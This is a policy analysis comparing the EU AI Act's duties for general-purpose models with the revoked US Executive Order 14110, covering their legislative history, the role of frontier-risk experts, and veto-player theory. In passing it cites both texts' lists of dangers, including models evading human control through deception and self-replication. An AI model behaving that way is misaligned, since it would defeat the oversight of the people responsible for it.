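# Whether EU law preserved frontier-risk experts' gains as US policy was reversed

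## The question, the experts and the two kinds of rule

In 2023 and 2024, researchers and advocates who feared catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence got their concerns into two important public policies, one in the United States and one in Europe. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to share safety test results with the federal government, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts extra duties on the companies behind the most capable models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the AI Act is still in force. Its duties for these companies began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI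 Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

European law may have protected these experts' gains better than American policy, which a president could reverse with a signature. But a law can stay in force while the people who shaped it lose their say in how officials apply it, and companies can ignore a rule that nobody enforces. Testing the claim requires some definitions.

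### Frontier-risk experts and other AI experts

"Frontier-risk experts" here means researchers and advocates mainly concerned with large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, through help with weapons, cyberattacks, or a system that its makers can no longer control. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, who left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. That month he signed a one-sentence statement, published by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the warning as a reason for global rules, according to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the same risks, has received more than $600 million, according to *Instrumental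 convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that disputes one of the two main arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe.

AI-ethics and civil-rights experts start from harms that already happen, such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias in automated decisions. Many of them regard the frontier-risk agenda as a distraction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions about superintelligence get in the way of effective governance. Both camps face opposition from people whom *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) calls accelerationists, who see regulation as premature and as a threat to innovation and geopolitical advantage.

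Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how far apart the two camps of critics are. It sorts 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety and ethics by keyword and maps who had written with whom. In the resulting network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields, and co-authorship is only a rough guide to political alliance. Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two complaints. Ethics researchers object that speculative catastrophes draw money and talent away from people whom AI harms now, and engineers on the safety side find it hard to turn a demand for "justice" into a specification.

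Much of the AI Act concerns uses such as hiring and credit, which are the ethics camp's focus. If lawmakers delay those rules, civil-rights experts lose something, but the position of frontier-risk experts may not change.

### Epistemic communities

The epistemic community is a standard concept in political science for studying experts who shape policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes problems in their domain, tests for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy project.

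Haas argues that experts gain influence under uncertainty, when officials face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock, and turn to people who seem to understand it. The experts' interpretation of the problem then affects what a government takes its own interests to be. If the experts also obtain posts inside ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the shock that brought them in. But Haas notes that leaders sometimes consult experts only to justify what they already want, and that the distribution of power between states limits what any expert network can achieve.

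Haas also distinguished such a community from a lobby because its members would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. This test is hard to apply to frontier-risk experts because they worry mainly about a large-scale loss of human control, which has not happened.

When do such communities persuade? The political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, gathered the answers from two decades of research. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, condensed her table into five conditions:

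1. The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers, and understand them and the other players.
3. The field has what Cross calls coherence: there are respected numbers, the problem involves natural or technical systems as well as social ones, and the experts' aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts step in early, or in a technocratic phase of the process.
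5. They are credible, and more cohesive and surer of their aims than their competitors.

Belfield judged that all five held for AI at the time. His "AI community" was wider than the group considered here, and included campaigners against autonomous weapons, protesting Google employees and several ethics institutes. He wrote from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was close to the movement he described. His forecast has proved fairly accurate. He expected the novelty to wear off, the terms of debate to become harder to change and the subject to become more political, leaving the community with less opportunity for influence, but still some.

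*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) provides later evidence on the third condition. It reports on a discussion among researchers who wanted to learn from the safety community's success, and attributes that success to structured evaluations with quantifiable results and to proposals that policymakers could add to existing frameworks.

Two older cases in Cross's review bear directly on Europe. Anthony Zito, who studied EU policy on acid rain, found that the EU gives experts many ways to influence policy but also gives others many chances to block their ideas. He found that experts do best early, before the costs of change are clear. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis followed a network of specialists who persuaded governments to include services in world trade talks. The specialists' influence declined once governments had accepted the idea. Some loss of influence after a law passes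 is therefore ordinary, and in Brussels it isn't necessarily a political defeat.

### Does AI safety qualify?

Scholars disagree on whether the people who worry about frontier risk form an epistemic community. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, say that they do. They looked at four places where the field develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They found overlapping groups united by effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and by concern about human extinction. Members of these groups had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which, they argue, ensures that the community keeps a voice. Their definition is looser than Haas's because it requires shared values and methods of producing knowledge,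 but not the recognised authority that Haas had in mind.

The doubts are about the experts' authority. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the newsletter Transformer, describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths. The field also seems to have few shared tests of validity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations openly. This is weak evidence, because one person coded only ten papers, and Navaie presents it as a pilot. But the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks is about 28%, so the practice is unlikely to be common.

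Fisher and Severini challenge the causal beliefs, arguing that experts who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about history and the nature of technological change, where technical training gives no special authority. Hinton seems to partly agree. He has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

Kalish (2025) takes a middle position in *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China. Kalish finds that the existential-risk movement had many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to win lasting influence in either country because its agenda conflicted with great-power competition. The case studies stop in 2024 and leave out the EU, the only one of the three where frontier-risk experts had a law they could cite.

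Cross offers the most useful approach because she treats epistemic communities as stronger or weaker, whereas earlier writers asked only whether one existed. Frontier-risk experts are strong on shared values and a shared policy project, but weak on outside recognition and agreed tests of evidence. Such a group is likely to do well while officials are alarmed and have few alternatives, and to be vulnerable once a rival with a clear message has influence with the government.

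### Survival, access and effect

"Influence" covers at least three things, which the following sections measure separately. *Survival* is whether the rules the experts helped obtain still stand. *Access* is whether the experts still have a say, through official posts, formal advice or regular contact with officials. *Effect* is whether companies act differently as a result.

A rule can survive without being enforceable, as the year before August 2026 shows. The duties for the most capable models applied throughout, but the Commission had no power to punish a breach, so a company that did nothing risked no fine that year. The duties probably still had some effect. The European Commission says that most of the relevant companies had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document for showing compliance, and that its AI Office, which supervises these models, held technical talks with them,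 though the Commission is assessing its own scheme here. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers arrived.

Experts can also have access to regulators without affecting what companies do. Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, chairs the Scientific Panel and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair. The panel is the body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. These appointments alone do not show that any company has changed a model as a result.

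### Regulations, orders and statutes

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments passing their own versions. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes regulations of this kind. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, must then agree on the same text. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 governments that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Amending or repealing the law must follow the same procedure.

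An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. It rests on powers that the Constitution or earlier statutes give the president, needs no vote in Congress, and can be cancelled by a successor with another order. A statute needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and repealing one requires the same process. The American counterpart of the AI Act would therefore be a statute, and there was no federal statute on frontier AI when President Trump took office in January 2025.

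People often say that the EU "entrenched" its rules. From here on, this report uses the word loosely, to mean whatever makes a policy hard to reverse: the number of institutions that must agree, the money that companies have already spent on compliance, the officials whose work depends on the rules, and Haas's experts in their posts. In the strict legal sense, entrenchment means protection beyond that of ordinary law, such as a constitutional right that only a supermajority can remove. The AI Act has no such protection. Lawmakers amended it through the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and which was in force by July 2026.

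### What would count as an answer

There are three competing explanations. The legal-form explanation is that Europe's rules lasted because a regulation is much harder to undo than an executive order. The slow-decline explanation is that Europe is moving in the same direction as the United States, only more slowly because of its procedures. The events explanation is that incidents and alarms raise and lower the experts' influence in both places, whatever the form of the rules.

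The slow-decline and legal-form explanations both predict that the AI Act would still be in force in December 2026, so its survival alone cannot decide between them. Defenders of the slow-decline explanation can always say that the decline needs more time, so it helps to fix the criteria before looking at the evidence.

| Measure | A different trajectory | A slower decline |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The duties for the most capable models keep their substance when powerful actors try to cut them | Lawmakers narrow, postpone or repeal those duties |
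| Access | Frontier-risk experts keep their posts, and officials act on their advice or give reasons for rejecting it | The posts lapse or pass to others, or officials ignore the advice |
| Effect | Companies change how they test, release or report on models because of EU rules | Companies do only what they had already chosen to do, and the Commission lets it pass |

The verdict is a different trajectory if the rules survive and the record on at least one of the other two measures is steady or rising. It is a slower decline if at least two of the three measures visibly fall. The last two rows allow for policy drift, in which a rule keeps its text but loses its effect because nobody updates, funds or enforces it. If the rules stand but there is too little evidence on access and effect, the verdict is that nobody can tell yet.

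Even if Europe met every condition for a different trajectory, the cause could be a well-timed frightening incident, with legal form contributing little. The American record offers a way to test this. If frontier-risk experts regained influence in Washington without a statute, the explanation based on events would be more plausible and the contrast between Europe and the United States would be smaller.

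## What the experts had obtained in Brussels and Washington by the end of 2024

### From exemption to chapter

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The proposal was mainly a product-safety law that classified AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, put heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, and left most others alone. A model that could both draft emails and rank job applicants did not fit because it had no single purpose to classify, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

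Governments first responded to the gap by proposing to write it into the law. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a text under which selling a general-purpose system would not in itself create any duties. Duties would arise only when someone used the system for a high-risk purpose. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the passage.

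The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had opened a Brussels office a few months earlier, campaigned against the exemption. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022 that general-purpose systems should have to comply with the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, 2022). That same month the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a legal opinion by Lilian Edwards that also criticised the Slovenian approach (Open Future, *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe*, 2022).

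The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so officials must have drafted nearly all of it before the chatbot was public. The position dropped the outright exemption and added an article that put requirements on general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. However, the Commission would adjust those requirements later, and a developer could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

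ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, before the Parliament had voted on its position. That position, adopted on 14 June 2023, went further than the Council's by putting duties for developers of "foundation models" (roughly what the final Act calls GPAI models) into the law itself.

The three institutions then had to agree on one text in closed negotiations called trilogues. In early October 2023 the Commission suggested two tiers of rules. All foundation models would follow good practice, such as documentation and testing, and those with significant impact would face heavier duties, perhaps including outside audits. "Size could be a criterion", an unnamed source told the news service Contexte, as quoted in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). A deal seemed close after the meeting of 24 October. According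 to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, the Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules on every foundation model.

The three largest member states, France, Germany and Italy, then objected. In November they circulated a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in the Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023), which also saw the paper, reported that it proposed imposing no sanctions at first. Two start-ups building such models, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed their governments to resist. Mistral's head of EU relations was Cédric O, a former French minister who had influence with President Macron, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing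 (2023) warned that the reversal could endanger the whole Act, and reported that the Commission had responded with a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note dated 28 November, sets out the terms on offer ten days before the deal. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, described its draft as containing "only very limited obligations". The draft identified models with systemic risk by two thresholds, more than 10^26 computing operations in training and at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

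Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a 36-hour session, and for the most capable models the result was stricter than the Spanish draft. The training-compute threshold fell to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the draft's figure. The user count moved to an annex of criteria that the Commission can consider. Developers of models above the threshold must also carry out adversarial testing, which the draft had not listed among their duties. The rules for smaller models were looser than in the draft, which would have made every GPAI developer evaluate its models. The final Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May.

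### Articles 51 to 55

These thresholds are set in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. The total number used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

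Under the Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a piece of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

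Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

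Article 53 requires developers of GPAI models generally to keep technical documentation, give information about their models to the companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

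*Article 55* contains what frontier-risk experts cared about most. The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
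- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure against attack.

The article sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and no official has to approve a model before release. Companies may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, but its drafters had not finished it by the end of 2024.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* is the most specific passage on which risks count. It mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but imposes no duty of its own.

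### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered far more than frontier risk. Its eight principles include civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and support for workers.

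The order's strongest provision on advanced models used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could seriously endanger security or public health. The order gave three examples of the danger: making it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

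The companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters and how these were protected, and the results of red-teaming, the American term for adversarial testing. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

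Pending official guidance, Biden's order required a company to hand over the results of any red-team tests it had run on matters such as biological weapons and self-replication, but did not require it to run them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which it had not finalized by the end of the year. Some lawyers doubted that the Defense Production Act authorized these requirements. A Mercatus Center brief argued that Congress had meant the act for concrete supply and production crises, and that it gave Biden no authority for parts of the order.

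Much of the rest assigned tasks to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Other agencies had to assess how AI might endanger critical infrastructure.

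On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The order does not name the institute, and no statute founded it. In April 2024 the institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions and had written for years about humans losing control of AI, so a frontier-risk expert now held a senior government post. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

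At the end of 2024, the experts' gains had produced more practical results in Washington than in Brussels. American officials had examined two frontier models before their public release, under agreements that either side could end, whereas the EU's binding duties would not begin for another seven months.

### What a developer owed for one model

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose text model with 3 × 10^25 operations, somewhat more than outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, and plans to sell it in Europe.

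Under the AI Act, the model is at three times the threshold. As Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out, a training run of this size requires the company to reserve computing power far in advance, so it can know before training starts that the model will cross the threshold. Its two weeks for notifying the Commission can therefore begin before the model exists. It must then produce the documentation, copyright policy and data summary required by Article 53, appoint a representative in the EU, and fulfil the four duties of Article 55. It could try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it would bear the burden of proof.

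The same model was at 30% of the executive order's general threshold, so the company did not have to report anything about it. If the company had trained the model mainly on biological sequences, the model would have been at 300 times the lower threshold, and the company would have had to submit a full report.

The cluster rule would probably not have applied either. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would finish this job in about three and a half days. A company that took 90 days and got 40% of the theoretical speed out of its chips would need a cluster with a capacity of only about 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the threshold. A company as large as Microsoft might have had to report its data centre anyway, whatever it trained there.

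The company never faced both sets of rules at once, because the European duties began on 2 August 2025, more than six months after President Trump revoked the order. The Act as passed also gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. For a model of this size released in December 2024, the company did not have to report to either government at the time.

### Who brought about the European rules

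Two campaign groups claim some of the credit. FLI's staff page for its head of European policy, *Risto Uuk*, says he "contributed to shaping" the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists having "defeated" the exemption among its achievements of November and December 2023. Both groups have an interest in claiming influence, though FLI's claim is more modest.

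Some outside evidence supports FLI. Politico reported that it had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it, according to a summary by the news site NEWS.am. Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act for a centre-right member of the Parliament, called FLI's people "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise. But the article treats Elon Musk's mass layoffs at Twitter as current news, which dates it to late 2022. It is therefore good evidence that FLI helped get general-purpose systems into the Act, but it can't show whether FLI influenced the systemic-risk tier, which the Commission first suggested in October 2023.

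In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, the EU team of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named existential risk from AI as one of its two priorities. Yet FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) does not mention extinction. It argues that small European firms would bear the cost of fixing flaws in American models, cites a language model's bias against Muslims, and draws on ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI. Many people in Brussels already accepted these arguments. That probably made FLI more effective, but it also makes the group's own contribution harder to isolate.

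The ethics camp made the same demand. In April 2023 researchers led by the AI Now Institute, among them the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, published a brief with more than 50 signatories opposing any exemption for general-purpose AI. They wanted rules to bind the original developers throughout a product's life, and they wanted to stop developers from using a legal disclaimer to escape responsibility. FLI asked for both. During the November crisis the Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* also backed the tiered approach, mainly because it would spare small companies from having to fix models they hadn't built.

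ControlAI's claim of victory looks weak. The timing of its campaign fits, and the exemption did fail. But the Parliament had voted for binding rules in June, the Commission had kept the tiers in its compromise, and several organisations were campaigning for the same result, including FLI with its *Save the EU AI Act* newsletter. ControlAI may have made it politically harder to give in to Paris and Berlin, but it offers no evidence that a negotiator changed position because of its campaign.

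The tiers have other possible sources. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* says the Commission probably borrowed them from the Digital Services Act, an EU law with stricter duties for the largest online platforms. Open Future noticed a resemblance to its own proposal of July 2023, written to protect open-source developers. That month, FLI was instead asking for the Parliament's duties to cover every general-purpose system, as Brakel and Uuk wrote in *FLI Position Paper* (2023).

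Frontier-risk ideas are easiest to recognise in the top tier: the computing threshold, the adversarial testing, the security of the model itself, and the list of dangers in Recital 110. AI Now's coalition had asked for none of these, and had warned that narrow methods of evaluation could become a box-ticking exercise. EU negotiators appear to have copied some of this content from Biden's order, which the EU law outlasted. The Spanish draft of 28 November, written four weeks after the order, used its figure of 10^26 and its exact definition of a floating-point operation. Recital 110 refers to "international approaches" and then lists lower barriers to weapons, the automated discovery of software flaws, loss of control and self-replication, all of which are in the order.

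The Council had been arguing over general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT's launch made the subject urgent. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory writes in *Coded for Privileged Access* that the launch put it "squarely on the political agenda". That is a little too strong given the earlier debate, but the articles officials drafted before the launch had little substance and many loopholes, and the binding duties all came afterwards. This fits Haas's account of expert influence, in which a shock leads officials to seek people who already have an interpretation of the problem. Without the shock, FLI's draft articles might have ended as a minor amendment.

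The politicians who wrote the law did not necessarily share the experts' fears. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, presented it in July 2023 as addressing AI in everyday life rather than "existential risks", according to Vanham (2023), in *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’*.

### Who brought about the American rules

The evidence on Executive Order 14110 is thinner, but it points more directly to frontier-risk experts. In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico, partly from a recording of an internal meeting, that the RAND Corporation had played a key role in drafting the order. RAND is a large research organisation with long-standing ties to the US military. Bordelon wrote that RAND had promoted provisions including the reporting requirements for the most powerful models, and that it had received more than $15 million that year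 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk.

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. The experts helped to turn that promise into an obligation to report test results, but the leading developers had few reasons to fight it because it required little that they had not already offered.

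### What the experts asked for and did not get

FLI's papers of 2022 and 2023 make it possible to compare demands with results in Europe.

| FLI's demand | The AI Act as passed |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI, whatever its later use | Yes, with the heaviest duties only for systemic risk |
| The Act's high-risk requirements for all general-purpose systems | No |
| An outside body to assess and certify each system before release | No: developers evaluate their own models |
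| Checks by developers on who their customers are and what they do with the model | No |
| An independent EU agency | No: the AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Advance information about systems in development | Partly: notice once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold |
| Access to advanced models for vetted independent researchers | No general right |
| Recognition of harm to "society as a whole" | Yes, in the definition of systemic risk |

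OpenAI had wanted the opposite of FLI on the high-risk requirements. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023, from documents released under freedom-of-information rules, that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that they should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The Parliament's text of that month dropped earlier wording that suggested they should be, and the final Act did not treat them as high-risk in themselves either. OpenAI therefore got the outcome it had asked for over the one FLI wanted, though it may not have been decisive, since other companies were lobbying too.

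The lack of a required outside assessment probably matters most for safety. Brakel and Uuk had wanted accredited auditors to sign off on a system before anyone could use it, because they thought companies should not police themselves. Under Article 55 the company chooses its tests, runs them and judges the results. The AI Office may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Act does not require an outside check before release.

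Some frontier-risk experts wanted much more than either government considered. FLI's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, and neither Brussels nor Washington adopted one. Nor did either adopt licensing for frontier models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also recommended to the Senate in May 2023. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that Congress was cooling on the idea by the spring of 2024. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path". He said his colleagues had become more realistic about AI's dangers, which he did not think included "an army of evil robots".

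## The case that legal form decided the outcome

At the end of 2024, frontier-risk experts had a US executive order and an EU regulation that listed much the same dangers. The order was revoked three weeks later, while the regulation is still in force almost two years on. The simplest explanation is that a president can revoke an executive order alone, but no one can repeal an EU regulation alone.

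No single author makes this whole argument. Political scientists explained why some policies are harder to undo than others, mostly long before anyone regulated AI, and journalists and lawyers described the revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) comes closest to combining the two. It discusses the revocation alongside the EU's AI Act and notes that Washington had struggled to pass federal AI legislation, but it does not attribute the difference between the US and EU outcomes to legal form.

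On this argument, American and European officials both listened to the experts in 2023, after ChatGPT alarmed them. Both then turned towards competitiveness, Europe most visibly at the Paris summit of February 2025. In Washington, Trump could revoke the executive order alone, as he had promised to do. In Brussels, anyone who wanted to weaken the rules had to persuade others who did not. The rules could therefore fall in America and survive in Europe even if politicians in both places cared equally little about catastrophic risk.

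If legal form decided the outcome, an American statute with the same contents as Biden's order should have outlived the change of president. A European policy that the Commission could cancel alone should likewise have been as easy to reverse as the order, though neither case arose.

### What each reversal takes

A president can revoke a predecessor's order without consulting anyone, giving reasons or waiting. Congress can pass a law to restore the policy, but the president can veto it. Challenging the revocation in court is also hard. *Between Two Fires*, a study of when presidents change earlier orders, notes that executive orders fall outside the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, and that few people can show the personal stake needed to sue.

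Repealing a federal statute is much harder than revoking an executive order, because the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate and vote. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress in January 2025, but they had only 53 senators. If Biden's reporting duties had been in a statute, President Trump would probably have needed some Democratic votes to repeal them.

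Repealing or amending the AI Act takes four steps:

1. The Commission proposes the change. The Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but they cannot introduce one themselves, and the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons.
2. The Parliament votes, by a simple majority of the votes cast at first reading, and can amend the text.
3. The Council votes, by its usual qualified majority of 55% of the member states with 65% of the population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Ministers who want to alter the proposal against the Commission's wishes must be unanimous.
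4. The Parliament and the Council approve the same text. If they still disagree after a second reading and a conciliation committee, the proposal fails and the old law stays.

A proposal that is not yet law has no such protection. The Commission can withdraw it unilaterally, as it did in 2025 with a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

Probably the best single argument for the importance of legal form is that the Council's voting rule made the AI Act much harder to repeal than it would have been to block. France, Germany and Italy, which had resisted binding duties for foundation models, have about 47% of the EU's population between them. Four governments with more than 35% of the population can block a law, so these three needed only one ally to stop the Act. To repeal it, they would need the support of the Commission, the Parliament and twelve more governments together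 representing another 18% of the population.

### Veto players and defaults

This argument rests on the political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Change becomes less likely as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each collective player, such as a party, agree more with one another.

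Suppose that the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, the current rules are at 6, and everyone prefers rules closer to their own ideal. A president whose ideal is 2 can move the rules there in a day. If instead three players with ideals of 3, 5 and 8 must agree, the rules stay at 6, because the first two want weaker rules but the third rejects any cut.

In his later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis adds that stable policy tends to make courts and officials more independent. If some governments dislike how the AI Office interprets the Act, they can overrule it by law only with a new majority in the Council and the agreement of the Commission and the Parliament. An American agency whose powers come from an executive order can lose them as soon as the president revokes the order.

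In 1988, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a related problem, which he called the joint-decision trap. He used it to explain why the European Community and Germany's federal system kept policies, such as costly farm subsidies, that few people would have chosen afresh. When all or nearly all member governments must agree, those that gain from a policy can refuse to end it. Without enough agreement, existing policies continue and new ones don't start.

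The AI Act fits Scharpf's trap only loosely, because the Council no longer needs unanimity to change a law of this kind. But his point about defaults fits it well. The Act set dates on which its duties would begin, so they would apply unless the institutions agreed to stop them. The main American reporting rule had the opposite default. According to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, the Commerce Department's proposal for quarterly reports would have required even companies with nothing to report to confirm that. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was responsible for the proposal, called the information vital to ensuring that models were safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks. But the rule could take effect only if the department issued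 a final version, and it did not do so before Biden left office.

Scharpf meant the joint-decision trap as a criticism, and it should worry frontier-risk experts too. A procedure that makes rules hard to weaken also makes them hard to strengthen when models change. The Commission can update the computing threshold without a new law, but adding new kinds of duty would need all four steps.

### Binding successors through agency design

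Lawmakers can also protect a policy by setting the procedures for administering it. In the late 1980s the American scholars Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators cannot watch every decision an agency makes, so they write procedures that favour the groups they want to help. The procedures determine whom the agency must consult, who has to supply information, and who bears the burden of proof. They keep favouring the same groups after the legislators who wrote them have left office.

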